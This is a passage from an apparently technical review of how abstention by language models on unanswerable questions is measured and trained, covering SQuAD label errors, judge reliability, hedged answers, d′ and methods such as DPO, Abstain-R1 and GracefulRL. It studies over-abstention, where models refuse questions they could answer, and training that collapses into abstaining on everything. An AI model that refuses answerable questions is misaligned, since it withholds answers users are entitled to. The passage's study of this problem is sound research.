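Counting errors requires deciding whether each question is answerable, whether each response is an abstention, and whether each answer is right. Annotators usually make the first decision when they build the dataset, and a program or a second language model makes the other two. If the grader marks a right answer wrong, this lowers attempted accuracy but does not change the false-answer or over-abstention rates. A mistake about answerability or abstention can change all three rates.

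### The SAGE-QA counts

Sekharan and colleagues tested eight model configurations on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0's public validation set, of which 4,990 were answerable and 5,010 were unanswerable. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without extra training, and three models with downloadable weights before and after supervised fine-tuning on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training questions. An empty answer field counted as an abstention. Any other response to an answerable question counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization, punctuation, articles and spacing.

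| Model | Exact matches | Misses on answerable questions (over-abstentions + non-matching answers) | False answers | Correct abstentions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,937 | 1,053 (165 + 888) | 426 | 4,584 | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,220 | 770 (171 + 599) | 564 | 4,446 | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3,236 | 1,754 (107 + 1,647) | 2,558 | 2,452 | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3,576 | 1,414 (120 + 1,294) | 1,447 | 3,563 | 71.4% |
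| gpt-oss-20b | 3,610 | 1,380 (112 + 1,268) | 1,992 | 3,018 | 66.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 4,681 | 309 | 597 | 4,413 | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 4,684 | 306 | 270 | 4,740 | 94.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 4,039 | 951 | 302 | 4,708 | 87.5% |

Claude missed 21.1% of the answerable questions and Gemini missed 15.4%, but they abstained on only 3.3% and 3.4%. Almost all of the difference comes from answers that did not match a reference. Gemini had 283 more exact matches than Claude and 138 more false answers, so it leads by 145 questions, or 1.45 points.

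The fine-tuned models' misses are not split this way, so their over-abstention rates are unknown. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the rate could be anything up to 19.1%. The fine-tuned models' false answer counts can still be compared. The two fine-tuned Llama models had almost the same number of exact matches, and the larger one leads because it gave 327 fewer false answers. The smaller one outscored both Claude and Gemini overall, although it gave more false answers than either.

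### Right answers in the wrong words

One SQuAD passage explains that solving one instance of the travelling salesman problem does not help with another, such as finding a short round trip through all sites in Milan. A model asked for an example might reply "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan". This answer is correct but scores zero because no reference answer has the same wording.

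Sekharan and colleagues therefore had another OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, compare each non-matching answer with the references and score how closely their meanings agreed, from 0 to 1. With this credit added, Claude leads 92.81 to 91.67.

The reversal depends on partial credit. More than half of Claude's non-matching answers (493 of 888) scored between 0.80 and 0.94, the range for answers with a meaningful omission or addition. If only scores of at least 0.95 count as correct, Claude gains 315 correct answers and Gemini gains 247, but Gemini still leads by 89.1% to 88.4%.

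In a separate pass, the judge received the passage and the question but no references, and scored whether the passage supported the answer and whether the answer was complete. At the same cutoff of 0.95, it accepted 846 of Claude's non-matching answers and 563 of Gemini's. The next table shows attempted accuracy under each standard, counting every exact match as correct.

| Standard for a correct answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
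|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 81.6% | 87.6% |
| Same meaning as a reference | 88.1% | 92.7% |
| Complete and supported by the passage | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Claude's attempted accuracy is thus 82% or 99% for the same answers, depending on the standard, and Gemini's six-point lead nearly disappears under the most lenient one. The over-abstention and false-answer rates are the same in every row.

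### Were the false answers false?

The judge also assessed the "false answers", which are answers to questions that SQuAD labels unanswerable. It accepted 385 of Claude's 426 (90%) and 517 of Gemini's 564 (92%) as complete and supported by the passage. If the judge was right, most of these were good answers to mislabelled questions.

That conclusion would rest on one judge with no human check. The judge accepted 94% to 95% of the non-matching answers to answerable questions, hardly more than it accepted here, so it may accept any plausible answer. Sekharan and colleagues say the acceptances only identify cases for closer review. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions come with plausible wrong answers by design. A good control would be to give the judge those wrong answers for questions that people have confirmed are unanswerable and count how many it accepts.

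Still, wrong labels could account for a large part of a strong model's false answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 questions labelled unanswerable by hand and found that 7 were answerable, which would be about 350 of these 5,010. A strong model would answer most of those. The estimate is loose, since a sample of 100 is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Wrong labels matter much less for a weak model, because 350 mislabelled questions would explain only a small part of the untuned Llama 3 8B's 2,558 false answers.

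The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B gave only 270 false answers. If 350 of the questions really are answerable, it abstained on at least 80 of them and got credit each time. It may have learned this from training questions with the same kind of labelling error. If so, its false-answer rate is low partly because its abstentions match wrong labels.

### What 10% mislabelling does to a false-answer rate

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions labelled unanswerable, but 100 of them are answerable. A model answers 5% of truly unanswerable questions and abstains on 5% of answerable ones. It therefore answers 45 of the 900 correctly labelled questions and 95 of the 100 mislabelled ones. The test counts all 140 as false answers, so the measured false-answer rate is 14%, almost three times the true rate of 5%.

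Model B is worse on unanswerable questions, answering 8% of them, but it abstains on half of all answerable questions. It answers 72 truly unanswerable questions and 50 mislabelled ones, for a measured false-answer rate of 12.2%. B appears to give fewer false answers than A because its unnecessary abstentions on mislabelled questions count as correct.

In general, if a share m of the questions labelled unanswerable are answerable,

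measured false-answer rate = (1 − m)f + m(1 − o)

where f and o are the true false-answer and over-abstention rates. This assumes that the model treats the mislabelled questions like any other answerable ones. The distortion is small when f is large. System X from the earlier examples, with f = 60% and o = 5%, would have a measured rate of 63.5%.

If 7% of the labels are wrong (m = 7%), the formula lowers the false-answer rate from the measured 8.5% to about 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 11.3% to about 4.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At m = 10%, Claude's corrected rate is negative, which is impossible. So either fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong, or Claude abstains on the mislabelled questions more often than on other answerable ones, perhaps because they are harder.

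### How common wrong labels are

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) manually examined 100 errors from a classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a passage answers a question. Half the errors were on SQuAD 2.0 and half on an adapted version of Natural Questions.

| Cause of the error | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | Total |
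|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier was wrong | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| The label was wrong | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| The passage had the answer, but not clearly in the context of the question | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Faulty or ambiguous grammar | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The passage made sense only with its title | 3 | 0 | 3 |

One version of Natural Questions wrongly labels the question "Where is the ileum located in the body?" as unanswerable, although the passage describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. The dataset's creators made unanswerable examples by replacing the annotated paragraph with a similar one from the same article, and the replacement sometimes answers the question too. Kirichenko and colleagues left this dataset out of AbstentionBench because many of its questions were answerable without any passage.

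The 26% figure is a share of the classifier's errors, not of all the questions. The classifier misjudged roughly a sixth of the SQuAD questions and a fifth of those in Natural Questions, so the wrong labels among its errors make up about 3% of SQuAD and 7% of Natural Questions. These percentages exclude any wrong labels that the classifier agreed with.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong labels in AbstentionBench by flagging questions on which four of the paper's models all contradicted the label. This flagged 11.1% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. One asks how many network technologies existed before 1973, and its passage mentions "about twenty different network technologies". The models all had the same kind of training and could share a mistake, so the flagged labels are only possibly wrong and 11.1% is not an error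 rate.

Two other parts of AbstentionBench, MediQ and MoralChoice, had the highest shares of suspect questions, about 32% each, and the way the questions were built is clearly at fault. The benchmark's creators made the MediQ questions "unanswerable" by removing most of the patient's history, but one is still answerable because it asks which operation removes the entire breast and lists mastectomy as an option. The MoralChoice prompts require the answer A or B and forbid replies that begin with "I cannot", while the label requires abstention. Excluding these two parts raised the abstention F1 of five differently trained versions of one model by 3 to 9 points.

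Automatically generated questions can have good labels. *AGent* (2023) describes a method for generating unanswerable questions for two reading tests, SQuAD and HotpotQA. In hand-checked samples of 100 questions per test, one SQuAD question and two HotpotQA questions were answerable.

### Labels that get worse as search improves

When a system looks up documents before answering, whether a question is answerable depends on what the system finds. A common shortcut is to label the question unanswerable if the search misses the documents that the dataset marks as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations. One question was why glucose meters detect only glucose. The search missed the marked document but found another one explaining that the enzyme in the meter reacts only with glucose. If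 a model gives this explanation, the shortcut counts it as a false answer, even though the retrieved document supports it.

A judge model, Microsoft's phi-4, read the retrieved documents in each case labelled unanswerable. It found the answer in 28% of these cases with the weakest of four search methods and in 72% with the strongest. Improving the search therefore makes the label less accurate.

Unlike the SAGE-QA study, this one tested whether its judge, phi-4, was too lenient. Phi-4 accepted only 4.1% of documents from unrelated conversations as sufficient, and a second judge accepted none. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly with the disputed documents from the first three search methods, and 1% without any documents. Agreement between the judges on individual cases was only fair to moderate, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

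Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons about abstention. Switching from phi-4 to the second judge changed 25.

### Detecting an abstention

The simplest detectors look for a fixed output, such as SAGE-QA's empty field or the words "I don't know" in the final answer box. They take little compute and are consistent, but they depend on the model following the format. If a model wrote "The passage doesn't say" in the answer field, SAGE-QA's rule would count it as a false answer. Sekharan and colleagues checked all 20,000 answers from Claude and Gemini and found no abstentions misclassified this way.

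Detecting abstention in free text requires a more flexible method. Some earlier studies measured how similar a response was to standard refusals, but Kirichenko and colleagues consider this too crude for the many ways models abstain. Most of the recent studies covered here use a judge model. Li and colleagues first search the boxed answer for about two dozen phrases such as "cannot be determined", then pass the remaining responses to GPT-4.1-mini.

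Several studies have compared their detectors with human readers. They include *AgentAbstain* (2026), on AI agents that should sometimes decline to act, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026).

| Study | Responses checked | Agreement with humans | Disagreements in which only the detector saw an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavi and colleagues | 50 | 100% | none |
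| *AgentAbstain* | 200 | 98% | 4 of 4 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 150 | 88% | just under half |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 84% | 13 of 16 |
| *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | 100 | 84% | 10 of 16 |

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), the judge agreed with human labels on 96.3% of responses. Percentages like this one can't be used to rank detectors, because the samples differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues, for example, deliberately included many rare outcomes.

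The direction of a detector's mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a detector mistakes 10% of System X's answers for abstentions. X's measured over-abstention rate rises from 5% to 14.5% and its measured false-answer rate falls from 60% to 54%, so X looks more cautious than it is. Three of the five detectors in the table erred mostly in this direction. Other detectors miss abstentions. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the judge, 96% of the responses it marked as abstentions were abstentions, but it found only 77% of all abstentions.

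Another weakness of the AbstentionBench judge prompt, which Li and colleagues reused, is that it includes the dataset's own label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be noisy. A judge that relies on the label in borderline cases will count a vague reply as an abstention when the model should abstain and as an answer when it should answer, so the model looks better on both kinds of question.

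### "I don't know, but probably X"

The SQuAD question about a 1937 treaty asks for a name that the paragraph does not give. A model might reply, "I don't know, but probably the Bald Eagle Protection Act." Kirichenko et al. and Lavi et al. count hedging as abstaining, so under their criteria this is probably a correct abstention. In SAGE-QA it would be a false answer. The human annotators in Li et al.'s study would also call it an answer, because they were told to ignore hedges if the response gives a concrete answer.

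On an answerable question, the same kind of reply with the right guess counts as an over-abstention under the first rule and a correct answer under the last. SAGE-QA would mark it as non-matching because of the extra words. The grader in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* accepts some hedged answers as correct, such as one about Barack Obama's children that begins "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but".

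This difference in rules explains many of the disagreements in Li and colleagues' audit. Some responses included a long argument that information was missing, then gave a definite answer in the box. The judge labeled these as abstentions, while the humans labeled them as answers. The judge also mislabeled plain negative answers such as "Neither" as abstentions.

For models that reason at length before answering, the result also depends on which text the judge reads. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the reasoning as well as the final answer, it counted more abstentions on unanswerable questions but also more on answerable ones, because the reasoning often contained doubts even when the final answer was confident. A user who sees only the final answer doesn't see those doubts, which is a good reason to score the final answer alone.

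Partial responses raise the same issue. *AgentAbstain* counts an agent as abstaining when it refuses the problematic step of a task but completes the safe ones. The paper's judge did not label these cases as abstentions until the researchers revised its instructions.

No rule for scoring hedged answers suits every use. Someone deciding whether to eat a bag of salad may welcome a hedged guess at the date, but a program that copies the date into a database will probably lose the hedge. A study can score hedged responses both as answers and as abstentions and report both sets of rates. If 10% of a model's responses to unanswerable questions are hedged guesses, its false-answer rate will differ by 10 percentage points between the two scorings, which is more than the gap between Claude and Gemini in the SAGE-QA study.

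## What the breakdowns show about alignment methods

Training a model to abstain usually lowers its false-answer rate, but this may be because the model abstains more often on every kind of question, not because it recognizes unanswerable ones better. A developer who only wants more caution can often get it more easily by moving a threshold or changing a prompt.

### Better judgement or more caution?

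A method that lowers both the false-answer rate and the over-abstention rate has clearly improved the model's judgement. Most methods lower one and raise the other. The sensitivity index d′, from signal detection theory, helps with these cases:

d′ = z(abstention rate on unanswerable questions) − z(over-abstention rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that abstains on 84% of unanswerable questions and 16% of answerable ones has a d′ of about 2, and one that abstains equally often on both has a d′ of 0. Suppose the model gives each question a suspicion score and abstains when the score is above a cutoff. If the scores for the two kinds of question form bell curves of equal width, moving the cutoff changes both abstention rates but not d′.

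System X from the earlier examples has a d′ of 1.4 and System Y only 0.8, although Y gives far fewer false answers. If X became cautious enough to abstain on 80% of unanswerable questions, as Y does, it would over-abstain on about 29% of answerable ones, compared with Y's 50%.

Unlike the Refusal Index, d′ needs no second run with forced answers, so anyone can calculate it from published rates, as done below. The bell curves are only an approximation, and some tests are easier than others, so d′ is best used to compare methods on the same test. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little.

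### Prompting

Yoon and colleagues instructed three video models to say when a question could not be answered from the video and to explain why, but this hardly helped. Discretion, the share of unanswerable questions that a model previously answered but now declines to answer, reached only 0.06 for VLM-RLAIF. It was 0.03 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Video-Qwen2 and 0.07 for the 72-billion-parameter version, so a tenfold increase in size did not make the instruction much more effective.

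Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo split each question into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video shows a cat at all, and counted any "no" as an abstention. This method outperformed the untrained model but not the trained ones, and it made evaluation about six times as expensive. The gain is consistent with the cat example, in which the model already had the information it needed to abstain.

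Other models do respond to instructions, but mostly by becoming more cautious. In the document study described earlier, the abstention instruction made Qwen3-VL-8B abstain much more on both answerable and unanswerable questions, but its d′, which measures how well it tells the two apart, barely changed, from 1.4 to 1.3. Adding an unanswerable example to the radiology prompts also had little effect on d′, which fell from 2.2 to 2.1, using averages over the 13 models.

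Kirichenko and colleagues had more success with a long system prompt that describes several situations in which a model should abstain or ask for clarification. The prompt increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly lowering precision. More caution by itself normally lowers precision, so the prompt may have helped the models choose when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

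### SFT and DPO in the video study

Yoon and colleagues also trained three video models with SFT and with DPO. The table omits Video-LLaVA because its figures are inconsistent. Excessive refusal is the share of the base model's correctly answered questions on which the aligned model abstains, and d′ uses it in place of the over-abstention rate.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Discretion | Excessive refusal | d′ |
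|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2, SFT | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| VideoChat2, DPO | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| VLM-RLAIF, SFT | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 1.8 |

The SFT and DPO versions of VideoChat2 have similar accuracies but behave quite differently. The base model had answered about 132 of the 300 answerable questions correctly. The SFT version declined about 33 of these, and the DPO version declined about 12. But the DPO version also answered about 42 more of the 300 unanswerable questions than the SFT version did.

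Yoon and colleagues conclude that DPO is a softer form of alignment that preserves more of the model's original performance. The results support this but don't show that DPO makes a model better at recognizing unanswerable questions. The d′ values are slightly higher after DPO, but with so few questions the differences could easily be due to chance.

The study's overall alignment score averages discretion, one minus excessive refusal, and a third measure called permissiveness. DPO beats SFT on this score too, by 0.69 to 0.62 for VideoChat2 and 0.69 to 0.65 for VLM-RLAIF, but nearly all of that lead comes from permissiveness. Permissiveness measures how many of the answerable questions that the base model declined are now answered by the aligned model, right or wrong, so a model can score higher by abstaining less. Without it, SFT and DPO are within about 0.01 of each other on both models.

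The rejected responses in DPO's training pairs may explain why it produces fewer needless abstentions. SFT shows the model a good answer to an answerable question but never shows it that abstaining there would be a mistake. A DPO pair can do both, by preferring the correct answer and rejecting "The question is unanswerable." DPO also pushes less on a pair once the model clearly favours the preferred response, while SFT keeps making the target text more likely.

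The first part of this hypothesis holds only if the rejected responses to answerable questions included abstentions. A simpler explanation is that DPO changed the models less. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, but their effects can still differ in size. A fair test would stop SFT once it reaches the same discretion as DPO, then compare excessive refusals. Training DPO with and without abstentions among the rejected responses would test the hypothesis directly.

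Both methods did worse on new material. On human-written unanswerable questions about videos from a different collection, VLM-RLAIF's discretion fell to 0.45 with SFT and 0.43 with DPO, while excessive refusal rose to 0.15 and 0.14. Its d′ was 0.9 in both cases, about half its earlier value. Much of what the models learned with either method was therefore specific to the kind of question they had trained on.

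### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

The video study adapted its measures from Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, who used SFT to teach models to admit when they did not know an answer. "Unanswerable" here refers to the model's own knowledge. Yang and colleagues took 8,000 trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA and had the model answer each one ten times. They then built training responses in three ways:

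- Absolute treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is correct. The model learns to give a correct answer to known questions and a fixed apology to unknown ones.
- Confidence uses the same rule but adds a statement of confidence to the answers, such as "I'm about 90% confident". One version uses numbers and another uses words.
- Multisample keeps all ten responses and replaces each wrong one with the apology. If the model was right nine times out of ten, it trains on nine correct answers and one apology.

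The next table shows the results for LLaMA2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA. Prudence is the share of questions answered correctly by neither version on which the aligned model abstains. Over-conservativeness is defined like excessive refusal.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0% | 0% | 73.7% | n/a |
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 0.7 |
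| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% | 1.2 |
| Confidence, numbers | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% | 1.4 |
| Confidence, words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% | 1.5 |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% | 1.5 |

Absolute makes fewer errors of both kinds than the prompt, so training clearly taught the model something about which questions it can answer. The Confidence and Multisample versions do better still. Yang and colleagues rank Multisample first on their honesty score, which averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness. But its d′ equals that of Confidence with words, so Multisample seems to refuse more often while being no better at telling which questions it can answer.

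Because of that caution, Multisample lost about 12 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided at most 18 wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points, partly because the study's accuracy score also includes replies that express ignorance but contain the correct answer, and partly because Multisample correctly answered some questions that the original model had got wrong.

On a set of unambiguous Google queries, Absolute did no better than the prompt (both had a d′ of 0.8), while the other three methods reached 1.1. Training on how often the model was right thus seems to generalize better than training on a single known-or-unknown label.

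These 2023 results come from a model that is now several generations old. Liang and colleagues argue that models trained this way often give formulaic refusals and become unreliable when questions are unfamiliar or reworded. More recent work increasingly uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model to abstain using its own attempts.

### Post-training without a reward for abstention

Most reinforcement learning for language models rewards correct answers and ignores abstention. To see the effect of this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a model series built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers openly released the model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response.

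| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After SFT | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Abstention recall rose 10 points during the DPO stage at both model sizes. This doesn't show that DPO is the best method, because each stage built on the previous one and used different data. Kirichenko and colleagues emphasize that RLVR made abstention worse, but it lowered recall by only one or two points on average. Recall also fell sharply during SFT on questions that lack necessary context, which the averages don't show.

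Reasoning models showed a much larger difference. DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B, had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for Llama. The recall of s1.1, built on Qwen2.5 32B, was 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen. Both reasoning models were more accurate than the models they were built on. The paper's headline figure of a 24% drop in abstention is the average of these two gaps in percentage points.

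Some of the drop may reflect a general tendency to answer more often. However, the models rarely over-abstained to begin with, so answering more often could not have helped much. Letting s1.1 reason longer generally made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

Both reasoning models learned by imitating written-out reasoning, a form of SFT, so this drop should not be attributed to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of the non-reasoning GPT-4o. That comparison is loose, since the two models may differ in many other ways. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

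### Rewarding abstention on unanswerable questions

For Abstain-R1, published in April 2026, Liang and colleagues added abstention to the reward. They first trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with SFT on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model tries each problem five times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

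| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | n/a |
| Wrong or false answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

Under this reward, if a problem is answerable but the model can't solve it, a wrong guess scores zero and "I don't know" loses a point. The reward therefore trains the model to recognize flawed questions, not to abstain when it can't solve a problem. The threshold for abstaining is also high. Suppose the model would explain the flaw correctly 80% of the time, and let q be the chance that the question is unanswerable. Abstaining then earns 0.86q − (1 − q) on average, so even a model with no chance of answering correctly should abstain only if q exceeds about 54%.

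Liang and colleagues compared Abstain-R1 with simpler methods and with versions that skipped part of its training. The table shows their results on Abstain-Test, converted to the terms used here.

| Version | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate | Accuracy on answerable questions | Attempted accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% | 60.1% | −0.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 40.8% | 23.2% | 50.4% | 65.6% | 1.0 |
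| SFT only | 48.1% | 17.3% | 55.4% | 67.0% | 1.0 |
| SFT with added RL questions | 21.6% | 24.1% | 47.1% | 62.1% | 1.5 |
| RL without SFT | 34.9% | 12.5% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 1.5 |
| SFT and RL, no penalty for over-abstention | 17.6% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 72.3% | 1.3 |
| SFT and RL (Abstain-R1) | 31.9% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 71.9% | 1.3 |

The base model was worse than random, abstaining twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. Every method fixed that, including the five examples, so all of them improved the model's judgement instead of only making it more cautious.

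The penalty for over-abstention, in contrast, only moved the cutoff. It reduced over-abstention but raised the false-answer rate, and d′ stayed at 1.3. A penalty half as large gave more errors of both kinds than the full one (36.1% false answers and 22.8% over-abstentions), for a d′ of 1.1. There is no obvious reason for this, so it may just be variation between training runs.

The fairest comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning is between Abstain-R1 and the version given SFT on the same additional questions for the same number of steps. On an even split of answerable and unanswerable questions, both would have an overall accuracy of about 63%. The SFT version gave fewer false answers and over-abstained slightly more, and its d′ was no worse. Abstain-R1's clear advantage was its attempted accuracy, which was 71.9% against 62.1%. This may be because the SFT version learned from solutions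 written by DeepSeek-V3, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts.

Liang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the most effective way to improve abstention without losing too much performance on answerable questions. This describes the trade-off correctly, but the benefit came from models solving more problems, not from getting better at spotting unanswerable ones.

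The improvement carried over to some subjects better than others. On the simple factual questions of Abstain-QA, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 35.8% to 60.6% and over-abstention rose from 8.6% to 12.0%, which raises d′ from 1.0 to 1.4. On Carnatic music, the abstention rate rose from 39.7% to 45.5% and over-abstention from 35.4% to 38.9%. The model could barely tell answerable from unanswerable questions about Carnatic music before training (d′ of 0.1) or after it (0.2).

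### Rewarding abstention whenever the model would fail

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give abstention the same reward whether or not the question has an answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns c and an error earns 0, with c between 0 and 1. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds c. The method doesn't require labels for which questions are unanswerable or too hard.

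This simple reward often fails in training. With c = 0.4, a small Qwen3 model trained by a standard method learned to abstain on every problem. That method makes a response more likely if it earns more than the other responses to the same problem. Once nearly all responses are abstentions, there are few others to compare them with, and the model gets stuck. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes certain.

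Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first term becomes hugely negative as success becomes rare, so the formula always rewards some attempts. As a simplified case, suppose every attempt at a given problem succeeds with probability p. The formula is then highest if the model always attempts the problem when p is at least c, and attempts it a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time when p is below c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.3, the model should attempt the problem about 29% of the time, whereas under the simple reward it should never attempt it. These occasional attempts make it possible to detect when the model has improved.

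This protection is limited because the method can learn only from successes among the sampled attempts. In a maze task with c = 0.8, training still collapsed into always using the fallback with 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64.

For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained one model to work at five levels of caution, each with its own value of c and instruction. The most cautious instruction was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, moving Qwen3-4B-Base from the least to the most cautious setting cut its error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points.

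More caution alone can't explain the rise in accuracy on attempted problems. Assuming the bold setting attempted every problem, it succeeded on about 21% of them, while the cautious setting succeeded on about 18% and abstained on about 73%. If the model had withheld the same number of answers at random, it would have kept fewer than 6 correct answers per 100 problems. Accuracy on attempted problems instead rose from 21% to about 67%, mostly because the model dropped wrong answers.

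These problems all have answers, so there is no false-answer rate to report. If answerability is judged by world knowledge, every abstention is an over-abstention, and the over-abstention rate is 73%. If it is judged by the model's own ability, most of the abstentions are correct, but Abstain-R1's reward would have penalized all of them.

Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence and then discards answers below a chosen threshold. They varied the threshold for RLCR and the instruction for GracefulRL, and plotted success against error for each. GracefulRL had more successes at the same error rate across the range for both model sizes tested. These curves are better evidence than a single pair of rates because they show both methods at equal levels of caution and don't depend on an assumption about bell curves. Part of the gap may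 come from RLCR giving less accurate answers, since its accuracy on AIME peaked early in training and then declined while its confidence estimates improved.

The evidence on truly unanswerable questions is weaker. On a sample of AbstentionBench, the average abstention F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 0.590. Arora and colleagues see hints that the behaviour carries over beyond mathematics. But 44.7% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on everything would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions. Greater caution alone could therefore produce a rise this large, and separate false-answer and over-abstention rates would show whether it did.

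## What the breakdowns show about training data

Two models trained by the same method can make very different errors if their training questions differ. Most studies that hold the method fixed vary the share of unanswerable questions in the training set, but how people or programs make those questions can matter just as much.

### How unanswerable training questions are made

Crowd workers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, which took a lot of labour. Later datasets mostly start from answerable material and alter it automatically so that the questions can't be answered.

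*AGent* pairs each SQuAD question with the ten paragraphs, other than its own, that have the most similar wording, which gives 975,520 pairs. Many of these would be too easy, so six reading models attempt them, and the program keeps only the 89,432 pairs that at least two models tried to answer. In some of these, the new paragraph does answer the question, so a final filter removes likely cases based on how many models answered and how confidently, which leaves 50,404 pairs.

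For UVQA, the video dataset, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions about altered scene descriptions. For object and relation questions, a program swapped the object or relation in annotations that list who does what to whom in each scene. For attribute questions, it replaced an adjective in ordinary captions from a second collection, for example changing one colour to another. This produced 30,000 training questions, 10,000 of each type, which Yoon and colleagues mixed with 30,000 answerable questions from an existing dataset, Video-ChatGPT.

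An automatic filter removed training questions if the altered description was ungrammatical or too close to the original, but people checked only the test questions. Annotations rarely list everything in a video. If a program swaps in a dog that is in the video but not in its annotations, the resulting question may be answerable after all.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, introduced SUM, a set of unanswerable mathematics problems. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, edit competition problems by deleting a key fact, making it vague or adding an impossible condition, among other changes. In one problem, the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 became "some positive integers". Two of the researchers reviewed samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits correct. The rate for GPT-4o was lower, at 67%, mainly because it often left the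 problem answerable or broke it in an obvious way.

### One kind of unanswerable question does not teach another

*AGent* tests fairly cleanly how much the method of constructing unanswerable questions matters. It trains the same six reading models on SQuAD 2.0 and, separately, on SQuAD's answerable questions plus the mismatched pairs. The two training sets share the same answerable questions and have similar numbers of unanswerable ones (53,775 and 50,404), so they differ mainly in how the unanswerable questions were made. The table gives averages over the six models.

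| Test | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| False-answer rate, SQuAD 2.0 | 21% | 70% |
| False-answer rate, mismatched SQuAD pairs | 51% | 19% |
| False-answer rate, HotpotQA | 14% | 10% |
| False-answer rate, Natural Questions | 39% | 21% |
| F1 on answerable questions, SQuAD | 85 | 87 |
| F1 on answerable questions, HotpotQA | 51 | 63 |
| F1 on answerable questions, Natural Questions | 44 | 41 |

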